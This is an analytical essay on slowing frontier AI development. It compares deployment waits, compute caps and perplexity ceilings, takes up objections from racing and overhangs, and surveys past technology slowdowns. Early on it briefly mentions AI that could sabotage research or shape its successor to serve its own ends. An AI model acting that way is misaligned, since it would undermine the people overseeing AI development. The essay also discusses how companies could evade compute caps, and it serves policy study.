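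*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a longer wait of perhaps nine months, which would also postpone the arrival of AI that can sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposed requiring a company to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one, so that outsiders have time to find its faults. If preparing a public release took several weeks, the total wait would grow by about as much.

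### Delaying one training run

In the simulation, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining produces only two to three days of overall delay. A company that postpones one run can still use its newest models to look for better methods, do experiments and improve existing models through further training. The postponed run can then use whatever the researchers found in the meantime. A rule that only delayed large runs would be easy to satisfy because a company could move the idle chips to other research.

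The simulation's structure may explain why Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post about a modified version of the AI Futures Model, points out that the standard version multiplies all past training compute by the current efficiency of the software, so a new method retroactively improves the results of earlier training. In reality, a company must spend compute training with the new method to get a better model. The standard version therefore understates what a company loses when it trains less but keeps doing research.

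Because of that error, the delay could be somewhat longer than two or three days, but it is unlikely to reach six weeks unless progress depends almost entirely on new pretraining runs.

### Research compute caps

A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The cap covers training, experiments, producing training data and running the AI agents that do such work. The company can use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

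Larsen and Dean roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their illustrative company starts by using 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. In their example of a paced company, the research share falls to 19 per cent and the customer share rises to 51 per cent, so a company can slow down without leaving its chips idle.

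The post on tenfold cuts helps explain why the effect is so large. It supposes that a company loses nine tenths of its research compute, in equal proportion from experiments, AI researchers and training. Progress through the explosion becomes about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would take six months on a fixed stock of chips would take about three years on a tenth of it. The post's reasoning leads to a simple formula:

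slowdown = c^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

Here c is the factor by which compute falls, β again measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly research effort depends on experiment compute. If ε is 0.6, effort falls by about 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent of compute lost. Less experiment compute slows discovery directly. Less training compute means the company needs better software to reach the same capability, which takes extra discoveries that are harder to make. If discoveries barely get harder, only the direct effect remains, but if they get harder very quickly, a tenfold cut makes progress almost ten times slower.

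A fall from 64 to 15 per cent is a cut of about 4.3 times. If a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, the same exponent implies that this cut slows it about threefold. An explosion that was otherwise six months away would then be about eighteen months away, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, since both figures come from the same group and similar assumptions. The group estimated ε by polling AI researchers, and the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes mostly from disagreement over how fast software is improving now.

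Enforcing a cap requires knowing how chips are used. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log every job with its user, chip type and chip-hours, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and convert different chips into a common unit. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

A company could most easily evade the limit by labelling capabilities research as something else. Safety research can also make models more capable, and the text a model writes for customers can become training data. A company could instead rent computers that the log does not cover. If the law let each company choose how to measure computing power, as the Californian bill would, a company could choose the method that showed the smallest share going to research.

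Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version on the proposal's website, argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company under a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent, or 1.4 times the legal limit.

Other designs are meant to leave less room for argument. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so it would gain little from secretly doing capabilities work there. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training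 runs in case the company evades the first two.

### A ceiling on perplexity

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limiting a result of training instead of an input. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Over a test text of N tokens, perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing blindly among eight options. Perfect prediction gives 1. A ceiling on predictive ability is therefore a floor under perplexity.

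Pachocki calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity is appealing as a basis for limits because a developer can calculate it directly, whereas judging whether a model is safe takes much more interpretation.

Pachocki also named four problems: results are hard to compare between companies, a score does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, models improve after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could solve the first problem by testing every company on the same text. They add that companies could game the measure. For example, a model that never produced the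 letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a company could also change how it splits text into tokens, or train for something other than predicting the next token, and it may be unclear whether such a change is cheating or ordinary research.

Gains after pretraining are the more serious problem for preventing an explosion. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into a SAR. The SAR could then probably build even smarter AI without crossing the limit. They still support the proposal because companies could later tighten a shared standard and add limits on other kinds of progress.

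### The estimates side by side

| Limit | Start and main assumptions | Modelled effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the explosion | SAR about 2 weeks later, TED-AI about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | January 2027; covers every small improvement | SAR about 2 months later, TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Same simulation, run to superintelligence | Superintelligence 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
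| 60-day wait | Same simulation, run to superintelligence | Superintelligence 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Late 2026; all other research continues | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |
| 15 per cent research compute cap | January 2027; rough estimate | Intelligence explosion about a year later | Larsen and Dean |
| Tenfold cut in research compute | Start of the period being slowed; chips then stay fixed | Explosion about 6 times slower | *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* |
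| Perplexity ceiling | Lasts at least a few months; later training continues | Possibly little delay to SAR | Larsen and colleagues |

The two sets of figures for waiting periods agree well, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's simulation, and the other figures come from the AI Futures Project itself. The agreement therefore confirms the calculation but not the assumptions. The simulation's forecast of the recent pace of progress at Anthropic was also poor. It leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which could make an explosion faster, and the possibility that data alone could run short.

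More independent work supports the importance of compute, but not the dates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if compute grew half as fast, AI's time horizon would also grow half as fast. This result depends on the assumption that experiment compute drives better methods. That assumption rules out a runaway based on software alone, so the paper can't show what a cap would do during one.

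Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's report. A company whose researchers start working faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, because they need chips to test their ideas. After accounting for those extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR guessed 80 per cent. The analysis uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, a tenfold cut in compute would make software progress about 2.8 times slower. That is well short of a sixfold slowdown, but the calculation leaves out the loss of training compute and of AI researchers.

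### What would change the ranking

The 15 per cent cap buys more delay than the 60-day wait partly because it is stricter. It would take away about three quarters of the illustrative company's research compute, whereas the wait would leave the company with AI researchers nearly as good as those it would otherwise have. A nine-month wait could well buy more delay than a 50 per cent cap. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, rates caps as similar to waits or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, it recommends both, because a cap slows progress at once and a wait has more effect later.

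The ranking also depends on how easily research labour can replace experiment compute, for which Whitfill and Wu give two conflicting estimates. If replacement is easy, a compute cap would cause less delay, and limiting the quality of AI researchers would matter more. If labour can hardly replace compute, a wait would barely delay the company, while a cap would slow it nearly in proportion to the cut in compute.

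Faster improvement between models would favour waits, because a 60-day wait would leave the permitted model further behind the newest one. If models improved more slowly, the same wait would do the company almost no harm. Lower returns to research would favour caps. In the simulated histories where the explosion ends for lack of chips, a cap could prevent it from restarting while the cap lasted.

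If later training can't turn today's pretrained models into a SAR, a perplexity ceiling could move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, because progress would stall at the ceiling until the developers raised it. Delaying a pretraining run would also set progress back further, perhaps by close to the full length of the delay.

These estimates assume that the limits start in time. In December 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for SAR was May 2027, and the group's other forecasters had medians later in 2027. The Californian bill, which combines a cap with a wait, would take effect in April 2027. If SAR would otherwise arrive on Kokotajlo's date, the bill would have one month to delay it, and after that could only slow the explosion. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", produce a delay of a year or so. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the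 length of the wait.

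## Whether competitors or stored-up progress would cancel a slowdown

Many critics of slowing AI argue that it would fail because rivals could overtake whoever slows down, and progress held back during a pause could arrive all at once when the pause ends. Other critics think a slowdown could work but would do too much harm, either by delaying medical advances that might have saved lives or by restricting freedom.

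### The race between countries

The blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known version of the race argument, which Grace summarised in 2022. He argued that pressure from people worried about AI would mostly slow AI development in the United States. Developers elsewhere would then reach dangerous AI first, and everyone's future would depend on those developers' competence and values.

This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The race could instead be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. The likelihood that racing ends in catastrophe can affect which game it is.

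Each cell in the table gives the payoff to side A, then to side B. With no risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, winning alone is worth 4, racing each other is worth 2 and losing is worth 1. The lower half assumes that if either side races, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. This risk halves every payoff except the one for mutual restraint.

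| Risk if anyone races | A's choice | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prisoner's dilemma) | Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| None (prisoner's dilemma) | Race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 50 per cent (stag hunt) | Restrain | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| 50 per cent (stag hunt) | Race | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. In the stag hunt, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing. With these illustrative payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk passes 25 per cent. If winning alone were worth 10, the threshold would be 70 per cent.

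Even in a stag hunt, A should race if it expects B to race. To avoid a race, the two sides also have to agree about the danger. If A puts the risk at 50 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent, B still prefers racing, so A races too. Evidence about the risk and ways to check on the other side could therefore be enough to stop the race in a stag hunt, whereas stopping it in a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for racing.

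Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. This plan suits a stag hunt, in which each country would prefer to slow down if the other did too. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would keep racing, and the United States would have given up part of its lead.

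In late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. The real gap may be larger, because American companies also have better models that they have not released. Lifland thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

However, Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs) and worse algorithms to steal. Copying helps a follower catch up but not overtake, so this effect would come late.

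Suppose American companies are six months from an intelligence explosion, Chinese companies are eight months behind them, and a cap cuts American progress to a third of its speed. The Americans now need 18 months instead of six. If none of the Chinese companies' speed comes from copying American work, they reach an intelligence explosion in month 14, so the cap delays it by eight months instead of twelve. If half their speed comes from copying, they catch up with the Americans in month 12, continue at half speed and reach it in month 16, a delay of ten months.

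In both cases the world gains time but the United States loses the race. People who mainly fear an uncontrolled explosion might accept that, but those who mainly fear Chinese superintelligence would not. Amodei hopes to avoid this choice by having companies in democratic countries slow down together, which could gain time without giving up the American lead. The slowdown could then last only about as long as the lead itself, unless China slowed down too.

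### Slowing the careful companies first

A similar problem arises between companies. Alexander also argued that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so that reckless ones would get there first. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason to worry about this. Safety costs money and time, because a careful company spends more on monitoring and waits whenever something looks risky. It can afford to do so only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, others would catch up, and companies would take more risks. (Mechanize, a company that was recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.)

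In late 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under SURA, people who think their AI company is endangering the world stop working there at once and warn the media and governments. Alexander wants to keep open an alternative, plan C, in which careful companies would build as long a lead as possible, use it to make their most powerful AI safer, and release that AI just before less careful rivals released theirs.

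Plan C is not Alexander's first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, then a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects the case against SURA but notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so the practical differences are smaller than they seem.

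Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C amounts to accelerating. He sees little practical difference between plan C and openly nationalistic plans to win the race.

How much plan C achieves depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careful company is one month ahead and speeds up enough to reach dangerous AI three months early. It then has four months to make that AI safer before its rivals arrive. But if the rivals learn from its progress and arrive two months early, it has only two months for safety work, and dangerous AI spreads sooner.

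A careful company could also pause without committing itself to losing. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that announces it has stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with others, and moves staff to safety and product work. If nobody follows, it resumes training, so it risks only the time it spends waiting to see whether others will pause.

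Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to get from a company than an actual pause. To keep such a promise, executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

A conditional pause limits the damage from slowing only some companies, but it still depends on rivals choosing to follow. A law covering every company in a country would remove that problem domestically, leaving only foreign rivals.

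### What piles up during a pause

An overhang is a stock of chips, data or methods that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. Suppose a law bans large training runs for one year. In a normal year, the available chips double, methods become three times as efficient, and better data makes training 1.5 times as effective. Together these raise effective compute ninefold. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows what happens under two assumptions about research during the ban.

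| Input | Research continues as normal | Research on methods and data stops too |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 times | 2 times |
| Methods | 3 times | No change |
| Data | 1.5 times | No change |
| Combined stock after a year | 9 times | 2 times |
| Delay that lasts after the restart | None | About 8 months |

If research continues as normal during a ban, companies can use all the progress they have saved up as soon as the ban ends. Suppose the ban lasts 12 months and a training run takes three. In month 15, companies finish a model as good as the one they would have had by then without the ban. Abilities expected in month 3 arrive a year late, and those expected in month 9 arrive six months late. Abilities expected in month 15 or later arrive on time.

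If the ban also stops research on methods and data, only chips accumulate. Doubling the chips provides about four months of normal progress (log 2 divided by log 9, or a little under a third of a year), so the other eight months of delay are permanent.

The first assumption is too pessimistic if AI does much of the research, because a year without new models is also a year without better models to do the research. But in Lifland's simulation, Anthropic makes up almost all of its six-week pretraining delay, which is close to the result in the first column. A law has to restrict experiments as well as training runs to get closer to the second column. One option Lifland and colleagues suggest would do this by making companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers.

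Algorithms are harder to restrict than chips. Carlsmith (2026) warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that better algorithms make any chips outside a limit increasingly powerful. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer who evades the limit needs only a ninth as many chips after two years to get the same result. A fixed limit would therefore weaken over time. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

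A sudden restart could also be more dangerous than steady progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a large overhang could cause explosive advances, and society would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems first. In the first column of the table, companies make a ninefold jump in one training run. A regulator could reduce that danger by lifting the ban in steps, for instance by allowing each new model only twice the effective compute of the last.

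Some opponents of a pause expect the opposite of an overhang. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, which a pause would break. Investors would leave, and only the slow general improvement of computer chips would still drive progress. If so, the delay would last much longer than the pause. wolajacy considers this a disaster, but it would be a reason to pause for someone who wants to prevent an intelligence explosion. This prediction conflicts with the overhang prediction about chips, since companies would not stockpile chips that nobody was paying for, but researchers might still save up ideas.

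### How much time safety research needs

Extra time is useful only if people can use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have had little point because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, just as they would learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He regards today's models as an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

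Lifland thinks that safety will take many years. Even if AI speeds up the safety work, he does not expect researchers to know with high confidence within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI pursue the goals people intend.

The two views use different standards, and part of the disagreement may come from that. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 20 per cent:

- If each year of safety work halves the risk, two years reduce it to 5 per cent, but getting to 1 per cent takes more than four years.
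- If each year removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, two years reduce it to about 16 per cent, and getting to 1 per cent takes 28 years.

At the faster rate, Amodei is right that two years would greatly reduce the risk, though high confidence would take longer, as Lifland says. At the slower rate, a year or two would achieve little. Nobody has measured the rate, and it could change sharply if AI took over safety research. Carlsmith expects that to help a great deal but points out that the AIs would also need time to do the research.

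Some people want to save a pause for later, when more advanced models could help with safety research during it. They also argue that political support for a pause might last only a few months, so using it now would waste it, and that if a pause came early and nothing bad happened, the public might turn against AI safety in general. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists these reasons and casts doubt on them.

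Waiting until the last safe moment to slow down works only if people can recognise that moment. In the earlier worked example, AI software eventually doubles in quality every month, so acting three months late would make it eight times better than planned. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes" now, so that governments and companies can slow AI down quickly if the evidence gets worse. This also addresses part of the worry about wasting political support, because people could prepare for a pause before deciding when to use it.

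Grace has criticised the related habit of treating temporary delays as worthless. A two-year delay would still give safety researchers two more years to work, though that may not be enough to make AI safe.

### What delay costs people alive today

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom models the best time to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people alive now.

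In the basic model, an average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch permanently lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choices were launching immediately and never launching, people would live longer on average with a launch as long as the risk of failure was below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

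Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. If safety work removes 10 per cent of that risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the formula gives roughly 19 per cent. At that level of risk, another year of safety work would improve people's prospects by about as much as the year's ordinary deaths would worsen them.

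With these inputs, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that it is best to launch as soon as possible if the risk starts at 5 per cent, to wait 8.1 months if it starts at 20 per cent, and to wait 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. So even in a model that counts the deaths caused by delay, some slowdown is worthwhile when the risk is high.

More elaborate versions assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system directly. Their proponents often favour hurrying to that point and then pausing for a few months or years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that the leading developer can still pause at that point without being overtaken. Bostrom thinks that it is unclear who is ahead and that any company's lead is only a few months.

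The results depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the formula would put the best launch risk at about 6 per cent, and a 20 per cent starting risk would justify waiting almost 11 years. Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom tests a large fall in the death rate before launch, and in one scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. The model does not estimate how likely such a medical advance is.

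The biggest objection is that the model leaves out people who have not been born yet. Bostrom does this deliberately and acknowledges that very long delays could be best if future people count. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he concluded two decades ago that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it reduced the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. That conclusion counted the vast number of people who might live in the future.

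### Controls that a lasting pause would need

The economist Robin Hanson worries that a lasting pause would require controls almost everywhere, because more and more countries, companies and other organisations can afford to build, buy or rent powerful AI. He thinks attempts to pause big changes have typically just blocked them indefinitely. He also sees little reason to expect dramatic gains in people's ability to control AI soon, so a pause might have no natural end.

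Proposals for a lasting halt involve extensive controls. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Possible penalties for breaking the treaty ranged from sanctions to destroying infrastructure, which would be violent. Carlsmith worries that international controls could concentrate power, and Bostrom warns that they could push the world toward totalitarianism.

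Carlsmith notes that frontier AI still depends on large numbers of specialised chips from a small supply chain. For now, a government can therefore monitor a limited number of factories and data centres instead of everyone's computers. This advantage shrinks as AI methods improve. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody can govern it any more.

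A temporary pause could also become permanent if it is repeatedly extended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares this to Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the danger small. Grace compares refusing to stop AI for fear of never restarting it to refusing to let someone put out the fire when you are burning, in case you can never get warm again. Grace also argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters believe, later generations will not forget about it.

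Grace's reply addresses the risk that AI development never restarts, but not the risk of surveillance and concentrated power in the meantime. How much control is acceptable depends on the danger it prevents. Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and he would greatly value a successful AI civilisation even without humans. Someone who disagrees with him on either point has reason to accept stricter controls.

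### When each objection is decisive

| Objection | When it is decisive |
|---|---|
| Foreign rivals would win | The rival prefers racing even if the other side holds back, nobody can penalise it, and who builds superintelligence first matters more than when |
| Only careful companies would slow down | No law binds the others, they do not follow a conditional pause, and they can make progress without copying |
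| An overhang would cancel the delay | Research on methods continues at full speed, and the dangerous abilities were not due until after the restart |
| The extra time would not make AI safer | Safety research reduces the risk too slowly for the time available, even with AI doing much of the work |
| Delay costs too many lives | Only people alive today count, superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, and the risk is already below the model's launch level |
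| The controls would be worse than the danger | A pause has to reach ordinary computers, no institution can reliably end it, and the risk from AI is small |

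## Past technologies that scientists, citizens and businesses slowed

Scientists, campaigners and companies have slowed valuable technologies before, often when a rival could have gone ahead without them. The slowdowns lasted from about three weeks to several decades. War, cost or weak demand contributed as much to some of them as restraint did, so it is hard to judge what they imply for AI.

### Fission secrets, 1939–40

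In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs this attempt at secrecy from the participants' letters and telegrams.

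In March, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University found the extra neutrons. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he went along with his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. British physicists and a team in Washington promised to cooperate. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team had made the same discovery but refused. They disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also feared that publishing late would cost them money for work on nuclear power. A mistaken news release had convinced them that Americans had already announced the discovery.

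The secrecy lasted about three weeks. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments about uranium.

In 1940 the physicists tried again and succeeded. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design. Fermi, under pressure from a senior colleague, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began persuading journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists. The committee circulated sensitive papers privately, and Breit expected to publish them later with their original dates so the authors would still get credit. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

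German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German project also lacked money and priority, so the figure may have mattered less than Weart suggests. The war largely explains why the physicists changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

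After the war, the US government took over from the physicists in keeping nuclear research secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information on certain topics secret by default, a rule that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites as a precedent for restricting AI research. The physicists' earlier silence had also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and guessed why. Secrecy withheld methods from a rival, but the people who kept the secret went ahead with their own work, and the United States had a bomb by 1945.

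### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA techniques join genes from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces alarm about them to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist objected, and Mertz dropped the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, or that linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria.

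About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued formal guidelines in July 1976 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw the research, estimates that the episode delayed the field by two or three years at most.

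The threat of losing federal grants helped to enforce the rules. Martin Cline of the University of California lost funding after he tried to treat two patients without authorisation in 1980. But Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes that the rules also hampered the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were, a drawback that matters for AI too.

Commercial interest then weakened the restraint. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In 1977 a researcher in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake and kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. Genentech, a new biotechnology company, avoided the rules by building its insulin gene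 from chemicals.

The scientists also had a selfish reason to act first, because a short, narrow halt of their own could protect the rest of their work. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's genes, and the resulting child can pass the changes on. In 2015 the organising committee of an international summit, with members from the American, British and Chinese academies, said that nobody should use it until researchers had resolved the safety problems and a consensus supported it, but the committee could not punish anyone who went ahead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos to protect children from HIV, and that twin girls had been born.

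A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later banned the implantation of edited embryos. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. The norm has lasted more than ten years with one publicly known breach.

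Weak demand may partly explain this. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give the lack of medical need as one of three reasons to wait at least another ten years. Three gene-therapy organisations, including an industry body, also called for a ten-year moratorium in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). A scandal over edited babies could hurt companies that treat patients already born, so restraint may suit most of this industry.

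The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos does not suit every company. Reports in 2025 identified three start-ups that wanted to edit embryos, according to Undark (2026). One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs Origin Genomics. That company hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. The norm also leaves laboratory work on embryos legal in several countries, so methods can improve even though nobody may use them to start a pregnancy, much like an overhang in AI.

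### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power marched, occupied building sites, sued and campaigned in local elections. They stopped it altogether in Austria, where 50.5 per cent of voters rejected the opening of the country's first nuclear power station in November 1978. The station, at Zwentendorf, was already complete and has never run. Construction costs can't explain the result, because the builders had already spent the money. On Long Island in New York, the county refused to take part in evacuation planning for the finished Shoreham plant, and the owner gave it up in 1989 after spending nearly $6 billion. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after almost fifty years of protest.

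It is harder to say how much the opponents achieved in the United States as a whole. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and ordered no more for about three decades after 1978. The slump began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made long building projects expensive. But lawsuits and new safety rules also made construction take longer, so opposition caused some of the extra cost.

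France had large protests too, but built most of its reactors in those years. Its central government gave local opponents few ways to intervene. Campaigners did best where a referendum or a local authority could block a plant, and accidents helped them keep their gains. Italy, for example, closed its reactors after Chernobyl.

### Modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups campaigned against genetically modified food. British supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. The new labelling rules and a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina to the World Trade Organization helped end the halt. Many national governments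 kept their own bans, and European farmers still grow very little of these crops.

Some activists also tore up test fields, so peaceful pressure doesn't explain the whole slowdown. The timing also helped, because few Europeans trusted official assurances about food after the British government admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Shoppers lost little by refusing modified crops, because the early varieties mainly benefited farmers.

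Growers elsewhere kept planting genetically modified crops during the European halt, and the area under them worldwide roughly doubled, from about 40 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004. Europe itself imported modified soya to feed its animals. The refusal had some effect abroad through trade. Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan.

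### The Nuclear Freeze

A pause between rival AI powers would most resemble the Nuclear Freeze. In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on compliance. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. Voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures that November, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983.

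The resolution did not bind the president. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, arguing that it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states. The two countries never agreed to a freeze, and the world's stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

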